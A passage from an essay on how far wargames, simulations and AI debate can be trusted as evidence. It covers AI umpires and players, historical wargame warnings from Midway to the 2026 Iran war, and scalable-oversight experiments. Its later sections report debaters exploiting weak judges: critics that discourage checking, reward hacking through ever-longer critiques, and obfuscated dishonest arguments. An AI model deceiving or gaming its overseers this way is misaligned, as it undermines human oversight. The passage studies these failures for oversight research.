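These percentages can add up over a game. If a convoy's failure depended on five free rulings in a row, each with a 15% chance of changing, at least one would change in about 56% of re-runs. With a 5% chance each, the figure would be 23%. This assumes the changes are independent and ignores how players would react to them.

Totals can hide these changes, as in the invented robot tasks, where the scores matched but the failures differed. Of the 378 actions, 271 succeeded under the rulebook and 279 under a panel of four AI umpires. Although the totals differed by only eight, the panel had reversed 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures.

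The number of rulings behind a conclusion seems to matter more. In the original games, a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work in six games out of nine. That result depended on 15 rulings, and it changed every time an AI umpire ruled again. The adoption of a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings. It occurred in all nine games under every adjudicator at first, and in eight of nine in a single re-run. Epstein offers this pattern as a hypothesis, since it comes from four findings in one exercise. The convoy's failure is fragile by this measure, because it depends mainly on whether control let the fishing boats through.

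The AI umpires gave little indication of which rulings were unreliable. Panel members made 1,511 rulings and never said they were unsure, although the instructions allowed them to. The panel was also about as likely to overturn the rulebook when its members nearly agreed as when they strongly disagreed.

None of this measures whether a ruling was correct. Epstein had no right answers to compare the rulings with, and no human umpires. The rulebook in these games was perfectly consistent, but it based its target on the player's own estimate. An action with equal numbers of arguments for and against had a 90% chance of success if its player claimed 90%, and a 30% chance if its player claimed 30%. A critic playing Red could therefore get almost any result by making bold claims. An umpire that changes its ruling in 15% of cases is a reason to doubt a simulated failure, but consistent rulings alone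 aren't a reason to believe one. Better rigid rules use data that don't depend on what the players say.

### How the design decides the result

Organisers influence a game before anyone makes a move. In 2000, Rubel watched a game in which Blue had to act quickly at the start of a conflict to avoid terrible losses. A small group of experts played Blue's national leaders, and the game's directors pressed them to decide fast. Blue struck first and won a crushing victory. The assessment praised the computer networks that had let commanders act so quickly. Rubel thought the game could not support this conclusion because the leaders had behaved unrealistically, without the political hesitation that would have slowed everyone down.

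Sponsors can bias a game without telling anyone to. Wong notes that organisers seldom invite people hostile to the idea the sponsor wants to test, and that sponsors face pressure to call their games successful. Schneider and Kofman also discuss why games so often confirm what their sponsors already believe. A judge should therefore take a failure more seriously if it happened in a game that the plan's supporters organised. If the critic chose the scenario, the umpires and Red's players, the judge should ask whether the planner would have accepted those choices beforehand.

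With AI players, researchers can easily test how much a wargame's design matters by changing one instruction and running the game again. Payne reported in February 2026 that AI players used nuclear weapons in 95% of a set of games. That figure applies only to those models in that game. Researchers would have to run other versions to learn how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the scenario, the available moves or the definition of winning. For example, if a game scores only the territory each side holds after the last turn, a losing player has little reason to hold back.

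League and Dawson tried such a change in games they reported in September 2026. The players found ways to back out of the crisis until the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran only a few games, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even if four games out of four ended peacefully, the true rate of peaceful endings could be as low as about 40%. But the direction of the effect is a useful warning that the judge should read the players' instructions as carefully as the result. A critic could give Red that one instruction, show the judge the war that followed and describe it as what Red would do.

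Comparing AI players with people helps show whether the AI players' choices are realistic. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues had national security experts and language models play a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed broadly but differed in many of their individual actions. That match is close enough for some purposes, such as finding out which parts of a scenario confuse players, but it only weakly supports a claim about an individual action, such as Red laying mines on day six. The experts aren't a perfect standard either, because an American who plays a foreign leader is also guessing.

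An AI player may still be useful to a critic who only wants to show that a counter-move exists. If the mines would work, it doesn't matter who thought of them. Whether the AI player resembles a real commander matters only if the critic also claims that Red would use the mines.

### Playing the game again

Players rarely get to repeat a wargame. Hanley (2017), in *Planning for the Kamikazes*, quotes an analyst who wrote in 1957 that no theory justified looking for solutions by playing a game repeatedly. Hanley finds that little has changed since, and wants institutions to repeat their games or pool data from everyone's games. Repetition would at least show whether a result was a fluke. Suppose that five teams play Red and one of them thinks of the mines. The true share of such teams that would think of them could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. Even a precise figure would not be the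 chance that a real navy would think of them, because a navy has months to prepare and a team may have a day.

The repeated games also need different people. Players who have seen the mines once will look for them, so a second game with the same teams tests a different situation. Rubel describes a large military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it came up in separate games. But its records were mostly comments from senior experts, and the organisers kept inviting the same ones. An expert who made the same point at five games could make it look like five findings.

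Keeping the moves and re-rolling only the dice takes much less work. Under the rigid table, each fishing boat has a 60% chance of passing the patrols, so at least one of the two gets through 84% of the time. With the 40% chance that control preferred under semi-rigid rules, at least one gets through 64% of the time. The judge can see from this that the mining wasn't a lucky roll and that the choice of table matters. But re-rolling can't show what Red's players would have tried next if the patrols had caught both boats.

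Computers can also take over more of the adjudication. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe Global 21, which the Naval War College calls the largest and most sophisticated wargame in its history. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days, and simulations were central to the adjudication. Compton and colleagues say that this made combat results more accurate. A program also applies the same rules throughout a long day, and analysts can rerun it afterwards.

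According to an article in War on the Rocks, technology has many benefits for wargames, but more of it doesn't necessarily mean better analysis. If the program's figure for patrols is wrong, it will be wrong in every battle, and players may trust the program more than they would trust an umpire. So a judge should check the program as they would any other simulator.

Large games also take more of people's time. Global 21 took about 6,300 person-days if everyone attended throughout, enough for twelve players to play a one-day game 525 times. Small games can't show how a large headquarters copes with hundreds of reports, which may be why a fleet commander wants a big game. But dozens of small games with fresh Red teams would probably turn up more counter-moves to one convoy than a single large game would.

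Blue could also test the deciding ruling without a game. On a few dark nights, its navy could send two fishing boats towards one of its own harbours without telling the patrols when to expect them. If the patrols stop the boats nine times out of ten, the umpires should not have let them through so easily. If the boats usually arrive unseen, the planner can no longer blame the umpires, and the debaters can discuss whether Red would send such boats.

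## Were wargames right about plans that were later carried out?

Sending two fishing boats past a patrol tests one ruling in a wargame, but testing the whole game requires carrying out the plan. Governments have sometimes carried out their plans after those plans went badly in wargames. The largest recent case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

### The Strait of Hormuz

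For years before the war with Iran, US officials played wargames about such a conflict, some of them at the Pentagon with dozens of officers and policymakers. In a June 2026 New York Times story, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump*, former officials said the games had repeatedly led to the conclusion that Iran would respond to a major US attack by closing the strait. About a fifth of the world's oil passed through this narrow channel along Iran's coast before the war. Iran closed it on 4 March, four days into the war.

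At a meeting days before the attack, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told Donald Trump that Iran would probably move to close the strait and strike US forces and allies. Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) reports this, summarising a Wall Street Journal report. A White House spokesperson told the Times that Trump had known Iran would try to stop shipping and that "the entire administration was prepared". She added that US forces had destroyed numerous mines and more than 40 mine-laying vessels. Her reply is compatible with what the former officials said, because a government can expect a closure and prepare for it but still underestimate how hard the strait will be to reopen.

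The simplest version of the warning, that Iran closes the strait whenever the United States attacks, had already proved wrong in June 2025, when US aircraft bombed Iran's main nuclear sites and Iran left the strait open. Iran has closed the strait after one of two attacks, which is consistent with a probability of closure anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

A narrower version fits both attacks. In *I Wargamed Iran for Obama. This Is the Worst-Case Scenario*, Goldenberg (2026) says that in most games Iran limited its retaliation until the United States had entered the war directly and Iran's leaders believed their survival was at stake. The 2025 strikes targeted nuclear sites. The 2026 attack killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and came with calls for Iranians to overthrow their government. But Goldenberg published this condition after the closure, and anyone who knows how two cases turned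 out can find a difference between them. The condition would be stronger evidence if it appeared in a game report from before 2025.

Most of those reports are unpublished, so outsiders can't check how many games ended in a closure, what the umpires ruled, or whether the US side did well in some of them. The participants spoke after the event, when games in which the strait was closed were easier to remember than games in which it stayed open. But their account has some support from people with different politics. John Bolton, who had pressed Trump to overthrow Iran's government by force while serving as his national security adviser, also said that the strait was always central to the discussion.

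At least one warning was published long before the war, although it came from a historical study rather than a wargame. Small Wars Journal's *Hormuz and Gallipoli* (2026) describes a 2011 study in which the Center for Naval Analyses compared Hormuz with the Dardanelles, the Turkish strait where mines and guns stopped a British and French fleet in 1915. The Center concluded that Iran could come out of a conflict over Hormuz weaker militarily but stronger politically.

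Correctly predicting the closure is different from predicting that the plan would fail. In CIMSEC's *Iran War Series* in June 2026, James Jackson lists the campaign's original objectives as destroying Iran's missiles and missile factories, destroying its navy, cutting off its allied armed groups and preventing it from getting a nuclear weapon. None of them concerned merchant ships. A critic who cited the games in February could have shown that the attack would probably do very great harm, but would also have needed an argument about missiles and centrifuges to show that it would miss its goals.

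### Right about the closure, wrong about the method

*How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, by Ewers and Tabatabai, reviews what US experts had assumed about such a war. The table combines their list with the Times account. Not all of these assumptions came from wargames.

| What experts expected | What happened in the first weeks |
|---|---|
| Iran would close the strait | It did, within days |
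| It would do so only as a last resort, to protect its own oil exports | It closed the strait to its enemies almost at once and let its own tankers through |
| Mines would do most of the work | Missiles and drones did |
| Iran's allied armed groups would strike hard across the region | They did less than expected, and the Houthis in Yemen waited a month |
| Iran would spare Gulf states that stayed out of the war, such as Oman | It fired on all six Gulf states on the first day |
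| The government would survive the killing of its leaders | It did |

The experts were right on the first row, but on only two of the six rows overall. The other rows can matter as much to a planner as the first, because they determine which preparations would help. At a Senate hearing in June 2025, the admiral who would soon lead US forces in the region talked about mines and minesweepers and didn't mention drones. The US Navy then retired its minesweepers in Bahrain less than a year before the war. Because minesweepers can't stop drones, that decision may have been less careless than it looks.

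The assumption about mines may even have made the warning easier to dismiss. A minefield endangers Iran's tankers as much as anyone else's, so mining the strait would have ended Iran's own exports. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said in June 2025 that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" for Iran. But with missiles and drones, Iran could choose its targets, and ships carrying Iranian oil kept sailing for weeks, until the United States imposed a blockade in April. If a Red player had closed the strait with drones in an earlier game, the planners would have had an answer to Rubio's objection.

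Mines have since become more important. Over the first few days of December 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards reported that mines had hit three tankers, then two, then three again, according to AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026) and gCaptain's *Iran's Revolutionary Guards Say Three Oil Tankers Hit Naval Mines* (2026). The Guards are a party to the war and had warned ships against using unauthorised routes, so their account of what hit the tankers needs confirming. If they are right, the prediction about mines looks more accurate in December than it did in March.

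Whether Iran closed the strait depends on the month, so a prediction of closure needs a date on which to score it. *Oil disruptions from Iran war to continue through next year, US says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that an average of 4.9 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait between April and June, roughly a quarter of the pre-war flow. By November, the Gulf's oil exports were back above 80% of their pre-war level, although Iran was still attacking ships.

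### How high did the oil price go?

Energy experts also ran exercises, mostly without the military. Axios' *A closed Strait of Hormuz was once unthinkable* describes two, from 2007 and 2022, whose organisers considered modelling a full closure of the strait and decided against it. Sam Ori, who worked on the 2007 exercise, remembers people dismissing the idea with laughter. The 2022 group, from member countries of the International Energy Agency, noted that a closure had never happened and would need a bigger response than the agency could organise. The agency says it had considered the risk in other planning. Anyone who consulted only the energy exercises would have thought a closure barely credible, although the military players were treating it as Iran's obvious move.

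The oil price in the 2007 exercise is one of the few wargame figures that can be checked against events. In the scenario, oil took a year to reach $165 a barrel. Brent crude, the international benchmark, peaked at $126 in 2026, although the disruption was worse than in the scenario. If the scenario used 2007 dollars, the gap is larger, because $165 then was worth about $250 or more in today's money. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), Brent averaged $84 in July and $91 in August. It passed $100 again in September and stood at about $95 on 2 December.

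The exercise therefore seems to have exaggerated the effect on prices, though the comparison is rough. The 2026 closure didn't stay complete for a year, China cut its imports, and the US economy uses far less oil relative to its size than it used to. In June the EIA expected weak demand to hold prices down (Schuler, *EIA Sees Weak Global Oil Demand Limiting Price Spike from Hormuz Disruption*, 2026). The crude price also doesn't reflect all of the harm, since US diesel prices reached a record in September (MarineLink, *As Global Stockpiles Dry Up, US EIA Rises Oil Price Forecast*, 2026).

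Forecasters who could watch the war also struggled, so it would be unreasonable to expect an exercise held 19 years earlier to do much better. On 7 July the EIA cut its forecast of the average Brent price for 2026 from $95 to $82 (李, *EIA猛砍今明年油价预期*). It expected traffic through the strait to be nearly normal by the end of the year. The truce between Iran and the United States broke down the next day, and by October the forecast was $98.

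### Warnings that didn't depend on the game

The Sigma games, which US officials played between 1962 and 1967, are much better documented than the Hormuz ones, because the Hoover Institution now holds original papers from six of them. They explored whether the United States could win a limited war in Vietnam. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) describes a game from late summer 1964 that tested whether bombing North Vietnam would make it give up. This was probably SIGMA II-64, judging by its date and subject. The US side bombed, North Vietnam sent more troops south, and the game ended with the bombing still under way and South Vietnam worse off than ever.

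Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found that the series kept reaching this result even as the scenarios, rules and players changed. Some players took it seriously. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, asked his superior why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had shown them to be ineffective. Others, including the air force general Curtis LeMay, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the defence secretary Robert McNamara, called the games useless or biased. One complaint was that the games gave too little weight to air power. McNamara thought they put human emotions above rational calculations of damage.

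It isn't clear that President Johnson ever heard about the results. Robert Johnson, the State Department official who ran the 1964 study, thought the president had probably read them, but Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that they got past McNamara. The United States began sustained bombing a few months after the game, and Saigon fell a decade later. North Vietnam responded much as it had in the game, so the game was right about both the outcome and how it came about.

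That route depended on a judgement about North Vietnam's resolve. Earle Wheeler, an American general, led the team playing North Vietnam and made it clear that he would not give in if he were in its commanders' place. If he had thought otherwise, the bombing might have worked in the game. His guess was good, but the consistent results across the series add little support for it, because US officials staffed the teams each time.

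The study's committee had also doubted the bombing plan before anyone played. The game strengthened those doubts, so its success doesn't show that playing was necessary to reach them. The committee could not suggest another strategy that would have prevented a communist victory. Policymakers felt they had no alternative, and a game in which one plan fails doesn't show whether a different plan would work.

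Japan had a similar warning in 1941. Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026) reports that in late August Japan's Total War Research Institute, where young officials and officers studied a possible war, concluded that Japan would lose to the United States. The writer Naoki Inose recounts that the army minister, Hideki Tojo, replied that real wars don't follow desk studies, and that Japan had beaten Russia in 1905 without expecting to. His reply was true, but the same argument could be used to defend any plan. Japan attacked in December and surrendered less than four years later, after a long war that wore out its economy.

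But the war ministry and the army's intelligence staff had made similar estimates without the exercise. Comparing the two countries' steel and oil would have been enough to reach the institute's conclusion. Wada writes in *Japanese Perspective of Total War* that the army and navy officers in charge of operations had also expected a long total war before it began.

### Sunken ships that sailed again

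In May 1942 the Japanese navy played through its plan to capture Midway, an American island base in the Pacific. Two Japanese officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, later described the game in a book. Okumiya, an umpire, rolled dice for an attack by bombers from the island, scored nine hits and ruled that two Japanese aircraft carriers had sunk. Admiral Ugaki, who directed the game, cut the hits to three, so only one carrier sank, and that carrier reappeared in the next stage. In the battle a month later, American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

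Ugaki did protect the plan, and the story is usually told as a warning against umpires who do that. But his ruling on the attack by the island's bombers was closer than Okumiya's to what happened in the real battle, where those bombers hit no carriers. Dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. The game had correctly shown that the fleet was vulnerable from the air, but the kind of attack it simulated failed in the real battle.

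Sixty years later the US military spent $250 million on Millennium Challenge, an exercise about war with a country much like Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red side. When Blue issued an ultimatum, he attacked first, with missiles from land, ships and low-flying aircraft, and with speedboats full of explosives. Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* reports that the attack sank 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier, and would have killed about 20,000 people in reality.

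The organisers refloated the ships and restarted the exercise. They also told Van Riper to switch on his anti-aircraft radars so that Blue could target them, and forbade his troops to shoot down incoming aircraft. Blue then achieved most of its objectives. Van Riper resigned his command and wrote that "the result was preordained". Restarting was defensible, since the organisers had spent two years preparing and had other things to test. But because they had banned the moves that beat Blue, Blue's later success was not evidence that its plan would work.

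Just Security argues that Van Riper's report accurately predicted what Iran would do in 2026. Iran's provincial commands had authority to launch on their own, much as Van Riper let his units act without instructions from above. Iran also used missiles, drones and small boats against a much stronger navy, and its government survived, as Red's did in the exercise.

The result that made the exercise famous didn't recur, though. Jackson writes that US warships had a nearly perfect record of intercepting Iran's cruise missiles, drones and swarms of boats. Iran put pressure on the United States by attacking merchant ships instead. The Navy may have improved its defences because of what happened in 2002, or the exercise may have exaggerated the attack. The events of 2026 don't show which explanation is correct, so they don't settle whether the game was right.

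### Warnings that were too dark

Exercises and forecasts that exaggerated harm are easier to find than clear examples of a game that predicted failure for a plan that then worked. In July 2004 FEMA, the US disaster agency, gathered officials in Louisiana to work through an invented storm called Hurricane Pam, which sent water over the levees of New Orleans. In the scenario, more than 60,000 people died. Officials hadn't finished writing plans based on the exercise when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

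Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people. It was a different storm from the one in the Pam scenario, but a planner who took the scenario's death toll as a forecast would have overestimated by a factor of more than 30. The flooding also happened differently, because floodwalls in the city collapsed, whereas the scenario had assumed that water would flow over them. Pam was still a useful warning that a flood could overwhelm the city's rescue services. A critic could fairly have used it to argue that the evacuation plans were inadequate, but not to estimate how many people would die.

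The 1991 Gulf War is a better example of a plan that far exceeded expectations. Stephen Biddle wrote in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that most official projections of the coalition's losses were more than ten times the actual number. These projections were mainly staff estimates and model results, and they predicted a victory with heavy losses rather than a defeat. A critic who argued in 1990 that too many people would die in the war could have cited them in good faith.

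### Why famous cases can't give a hit rate

Japan, Midway, Vietnam, Hormuz and New Orleans count as five correct warnings out of five if we ignore the errors about how things went wrong. People know about these cases because a disaster followed, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were, the true share of correct warnings could be as low as about 48%.

Suppose that 200 games each warn that a plan would fail, and governments carry out 100 of the plans unchanged. Forty fail and 60 work, so 40% of the warnings that were tested were right. Historians and journalists then write about 20 of the 40 failures, because people want to know who predicted them, and about one of the 60 successes. Anyone who relies on these accounts will find that 20 of 21 warnings were right, or 95%.

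Scholars have a good reason to choose games that warned against a plan that later failed. Jacquelyn Schneider told the Hoover Institution that the Sigma games interested her as a puzzle because they "really should have mattered but didn't". A game that warned against a plan that then worked is less of a puzzle, and its players have no reason to bring it up.

The other 100 plans in the example are missing because governments changed or dropped them, so nobody found out whether the original versions would have failed. If officials mostly heed the convincing warnings, the plans they carry out unchanged are the ones with weaker warnings against them. That would make the games look less accurate than they are, while choosing famous cases has the opposite effect. Earlier US presidents also considered attacking Iran but decided against a war like that of 2026, so there is no result to count, whether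 or not the games influenced them.

A warning that officials only partly heed is even harder to score. The Times suggests that Iran may have laid fewer mines than expected because US forces attacked its mine-laying boats. If so, the prediction about mines was wrong partly because planners acted on it. A sound warning can look like a false alarm when planners remove the danger, just as it can when operators prevent a predicted traffic jam.

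The famous cases also include too few plans that worked. An officer who predicts that every war will be longer and costlier than its planners expect would have been right about Japan, Vietnam and Iran but wrong about the Gulf in 1991. To tell whether a game is more informative than this officer, a judge needs to know how often games predict failure for plans that succeed. If they predict failure for 90% of plans that fail and 80% of plans that succeed, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, and a prediction of failure should raise a judge's estimate of the chance of failure from 20% to only 22%.

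### What a fair count would need

Somebody would have to list the games before anyone knew the outcomes. Many games are secret, but an audit office with access to classified files, such as GAO, could keep the list and publish only the totals. Each entry should include the prediction, the conditions under which it applies, how the plan would fail and a date for scoring it. For Hormuz, the prediction might have been that if the United States tried to overthrow Iran's government, Iran would stop most tanker traffic within a month, mainly with mines. Scorers could then have marked the prediction right about the closure and wrong about the mines, without relying on anyone's memory.

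The list should also record how the plan changed between the game and the real attempt. People who haven't seen the prediction should judge whether the plan failed, because anyone who has read about Van Riper's speedboats will pay more attention to speedboats in the real attempt. The totals should include successes as well as failures, both in the games and in reality.

The auditors should also ask experts for a forecast before each game. In 1941 and 1964, people who hadn't relied on a game expected much the same result. If games are right 70% of the time and the same experts' earlier forecasts are right 68% of the time, a wargame adds almost nothing to a critic's opinion and should hardly change the judge's estimate, though it may still be worth playing for its surprises.

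Wars are too rare for such a count to become precise soon, so the auditors would have to include plans for smaller efforts, such as supply operations and disaster responses. The results might not apply to a decision about war.

Predictions from recent games could go on the list now. Schneider and Ganz describe games about defending Taiwan against China in which the war was bloody and hard to control, and quickly used up American munitions. The organisers could write down how many missiles they expect the United States to fire in the first month, and which shortages would follow. If China never attacks, those predictions should be listed as untested, not as false alarms.

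## Can a judge who knows less than the debaters assess simulation evidence?

Until somebody keeps such a list, a judge has to weigh a wargame or a simulator run largely by what the debaters say about it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which AI debaters show simulation runs to a weaker judge, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from debates about maths, programs, stories and scientific facts, and from courts, where juries have heard rival experts' simulations for decades. How far any of it applies depends on whether the judge could check the evidence directly. A judge can have a simulation run again, but can't tell from the output how closely it matches reality.

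### Evidence the judge could check

In the closest experiment, some debaters had a calculator and the judge did not. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, used 100 grade-school maths problems, with the small model GPT-4o mini as the judge. They measured how much better an AI scored when it argued for the true answer than when it argued for the false one. This advantage was larger in debate than in any other method they tried, while letting the judge question a single AI adviser worked worse than letting the judge answer alone. But a calculator is much easier to argue about than a simulator, because it is never wrong and anyone can catch a misreported sum by working it out by hand.

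Their choice of measure matters for simulations too. A judge who believes everything an AI says will usually be right if the AI is usually honest, and in their trials Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time. The same judge would also believe a critic that had found a bug in a traffic simulator and used it to support its case.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the AI judge verified the critic's objections. They used 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles, and the judge saw both the problem and the proposed answer. If a critic named an input on which a program failed, the judge could trace the program on that input. In three of the five pairings of debater and judge, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 compared with hearing only the proposer's defence. It made no measurable difference in the other two.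 Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers.

In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the critic seems to have discouraged the judge from checking. When the judge reached a correct verdict, it had verified the answer itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. A judge who sees a critic's simulation could easily make the same mistake and treat the simulation as a substitute for its own checking.

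The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all the benefit, and later rebuttals rarely changed a verdict. Rebuttals may matter more when the evidence is a simulation, because a planner whose plan fails in simulation needs a chance to tell the judge what the simulator leaves out.

In other experiments, the judge can't see the evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters argued about a passage, and the judge could read only the lines they quoted. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Goodman and Shah found that AI judges without access to the text did better after a debate than when they answered alone. The results were mixed on tasks where nothing was hidden.

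A genuine quotation, like a genuine simulator run, can mislead by omission. It proves that the words are in the text, but the debater may have left out the next paragraph. Reading the full text settles a question about a story, but even a simulator's complete log doesn't settle what real drivers would do. The debates in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) may be closer to the simulator case, since GPT-4o debaters cited references for and against claims about COVID-19 and the judges couldn't open those references.

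### Evidence the judge had to take on trust

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested people on facts about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words, and the judges had no source text or data to check them against. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Judges who instead questioned a single AI arguing for one answer didn't improve.

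That is a real gain, but guessing would have scored 50%. The percentages match 38 correct judges out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. With so few judges, the true accuracy after a debate could be from about 47% to 68%. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3%. When the researchers hadn't given AI judges a false belief to start from, the results varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

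Style can also sway a judge who can't check the substance. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each judged one of 68 debates about a detective story they hadn't read. The debaters could not invent facts, but in most of the debates one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or early framing to sway the judge. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had already changed an AI judge's verdict. Only 30% of the judges could say which side had used the manipulation.

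Speaking order seems to have mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If a critic opens with a simulated disaster, it would be sensible to have another judge hear the planner first. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. It isn't clear that looking for physical evidence caused the difference, and a simulation could confuse a judge who tried it, because a video of stranded cars looks like physical evidence but is a product of the critic's argument.

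Letting judges do their own research doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 people 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from an early version of GPT-4, knew that such answers were usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. They were about 74% accurate, but would have scored 75% by accepting every AI answer. Ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer scored 73%. Research also made the participants more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, perhaps because they treated each confirmed detail as evidence for the whole answer.

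A judge with access to the critic's simulator could go wrong in the same way. They might rerun the evacuation, find the same 60,000 people stranded, confirm the number of lanes on a map and feel surer each time, without testing the assumption that matters. Recchia and colleagues tested only a single AI adviser in that study, so an opponent may still help. In their earlier study of 192 people, reading arguments for both answers improved accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, but not overall.

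Debaters trained to win may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses without being told to. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained a model both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In early trials with no limit on length, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won nearly every debate because the judge favored length. When the researchers limited the length of critiques, debate raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, about 45% of the way to the 77.3% that the model reached when trained on the right answers. The judge also stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic.

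A simulator can produce as much output as a critic wants. The limits that worked in these trials were at most 150 words. Limits that short would stop a critic from overwhelming the judge with traffic data, but they would also leave little room to explain how a jam forms.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the mistake

Even a careful and unbiased judge relies on the debaters to find errors. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano held debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. They called these obfuscated arguments.

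To build one, the debater picks a sub-claim that would support the desired answer, sounds natural and is about 50% likely to be true even if that answer is wrong. The debater argues for it and repeats the process. After enough rounds, some of the sub-claims are almost certainly false, but the debater doesn't know which, so can't reveal them under questioning.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is the product of smaller numbers. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which would be able to find the factors, which is far too hard. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge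 hears the same exchange in both cases. Random checks seldom help. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 has only a 2% chance of finding it.

A large simulator can produce an obfuscated argument without anyone intending it. In the invented evacuation, 12,500 people an hour need to get out, and the critic's program shows 10,000. Suppose that 20 of the program's settings, such as the gap between cars or the time a driver takes to merge, are slightly too pessimistic, and that each lowers the flow by 1.1%. Together they lower it by a fifth, which accounts for the whole shortfall. Each error is too small for a survey to detect. The planner may know from other evacuations that the total is wrong and still be unable to name one wrong setting, and the critic may not know of one either.

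Irving and colleagues' halving method can't find this error, because the program computes every step correctly. Holland and colleagues study a related method that also works for computations with random steps. One debater states the probability of each next step, the other can stop and dispute one of these probabilities, and the judge settles only that dispute. This lets a judge oversee a computation too long to run, but the method still checks only the computation.

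Sometimes the debater knows more than it can explain. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may reach an answer in a few steps, but that a version of the same reasoning that a person can judge may be too long even for the AI to write out. A planner that had studied thousands of traffic programs might recognise a bad one almost at once, but have no argument that the judge could check.

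### Putting a probability on each part

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each sub-claim a probability, not find the false one. The prover must then choose a sub-claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim until it reaches something a person can judge. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

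Suppose the critic is the prover, the planner is the estimator, and the critic's simulation depends on 20 settings all being right. The planner gives each a 90% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 12%. To defend the simulation, the critic has to show which of the planner's figures is too low, and it can't do this reliably if it doesn't know which settings are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always find probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth, without using much more computation than the prover. A dishonest prover therefore gains nothing, on average, by obfuscating.

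An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion stays about as likely when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Suppose a critic offers five independent pieces of evidence that the evacuation would fail, any three of which would be enough. If each is 90% likely to be right, the conclusion is 99% likely, and if each is 80% likely, it is still 94% likely. If the argument needs all five, the same change lowers the conclusion's probability from 59% to 33%. Five runs of one traffic program wouldn't count as five independent pieces, because they share the program's errors. A road count, a hand calculation and the record of another city's evacuation might come close to counting as three.

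The exact condition has proved hard to state. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using probabilities that depended on other sub-claims, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 revision corrects this by considering changes in the overall probability of each sub-claim. The proof also assumes that the human answers at the end of the debate are correct, but if the last question is whether drivers will obey the police in a hurricane, the judge may not know.

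The method rejects false claims, but it also rejects true claims for which debaters can't find a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety. It is safe if the planner has to prove that the evacuation would work, because the city then rejects a plan that nobody can properly defend. But if the critic has to prove that the evacuation would fail, the method rejects a correct warning that lacks a stable argument, and the city goes ahead with a bad plan. Whoever sets up the debate should therefore decide which mistake would be worse before assigning the burden of proof.

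Li and colleagues allow more delicate arguments if the judge can afford more debates. In their method, one debate catches a wrong answer with a probability of about

1 / ρ^d

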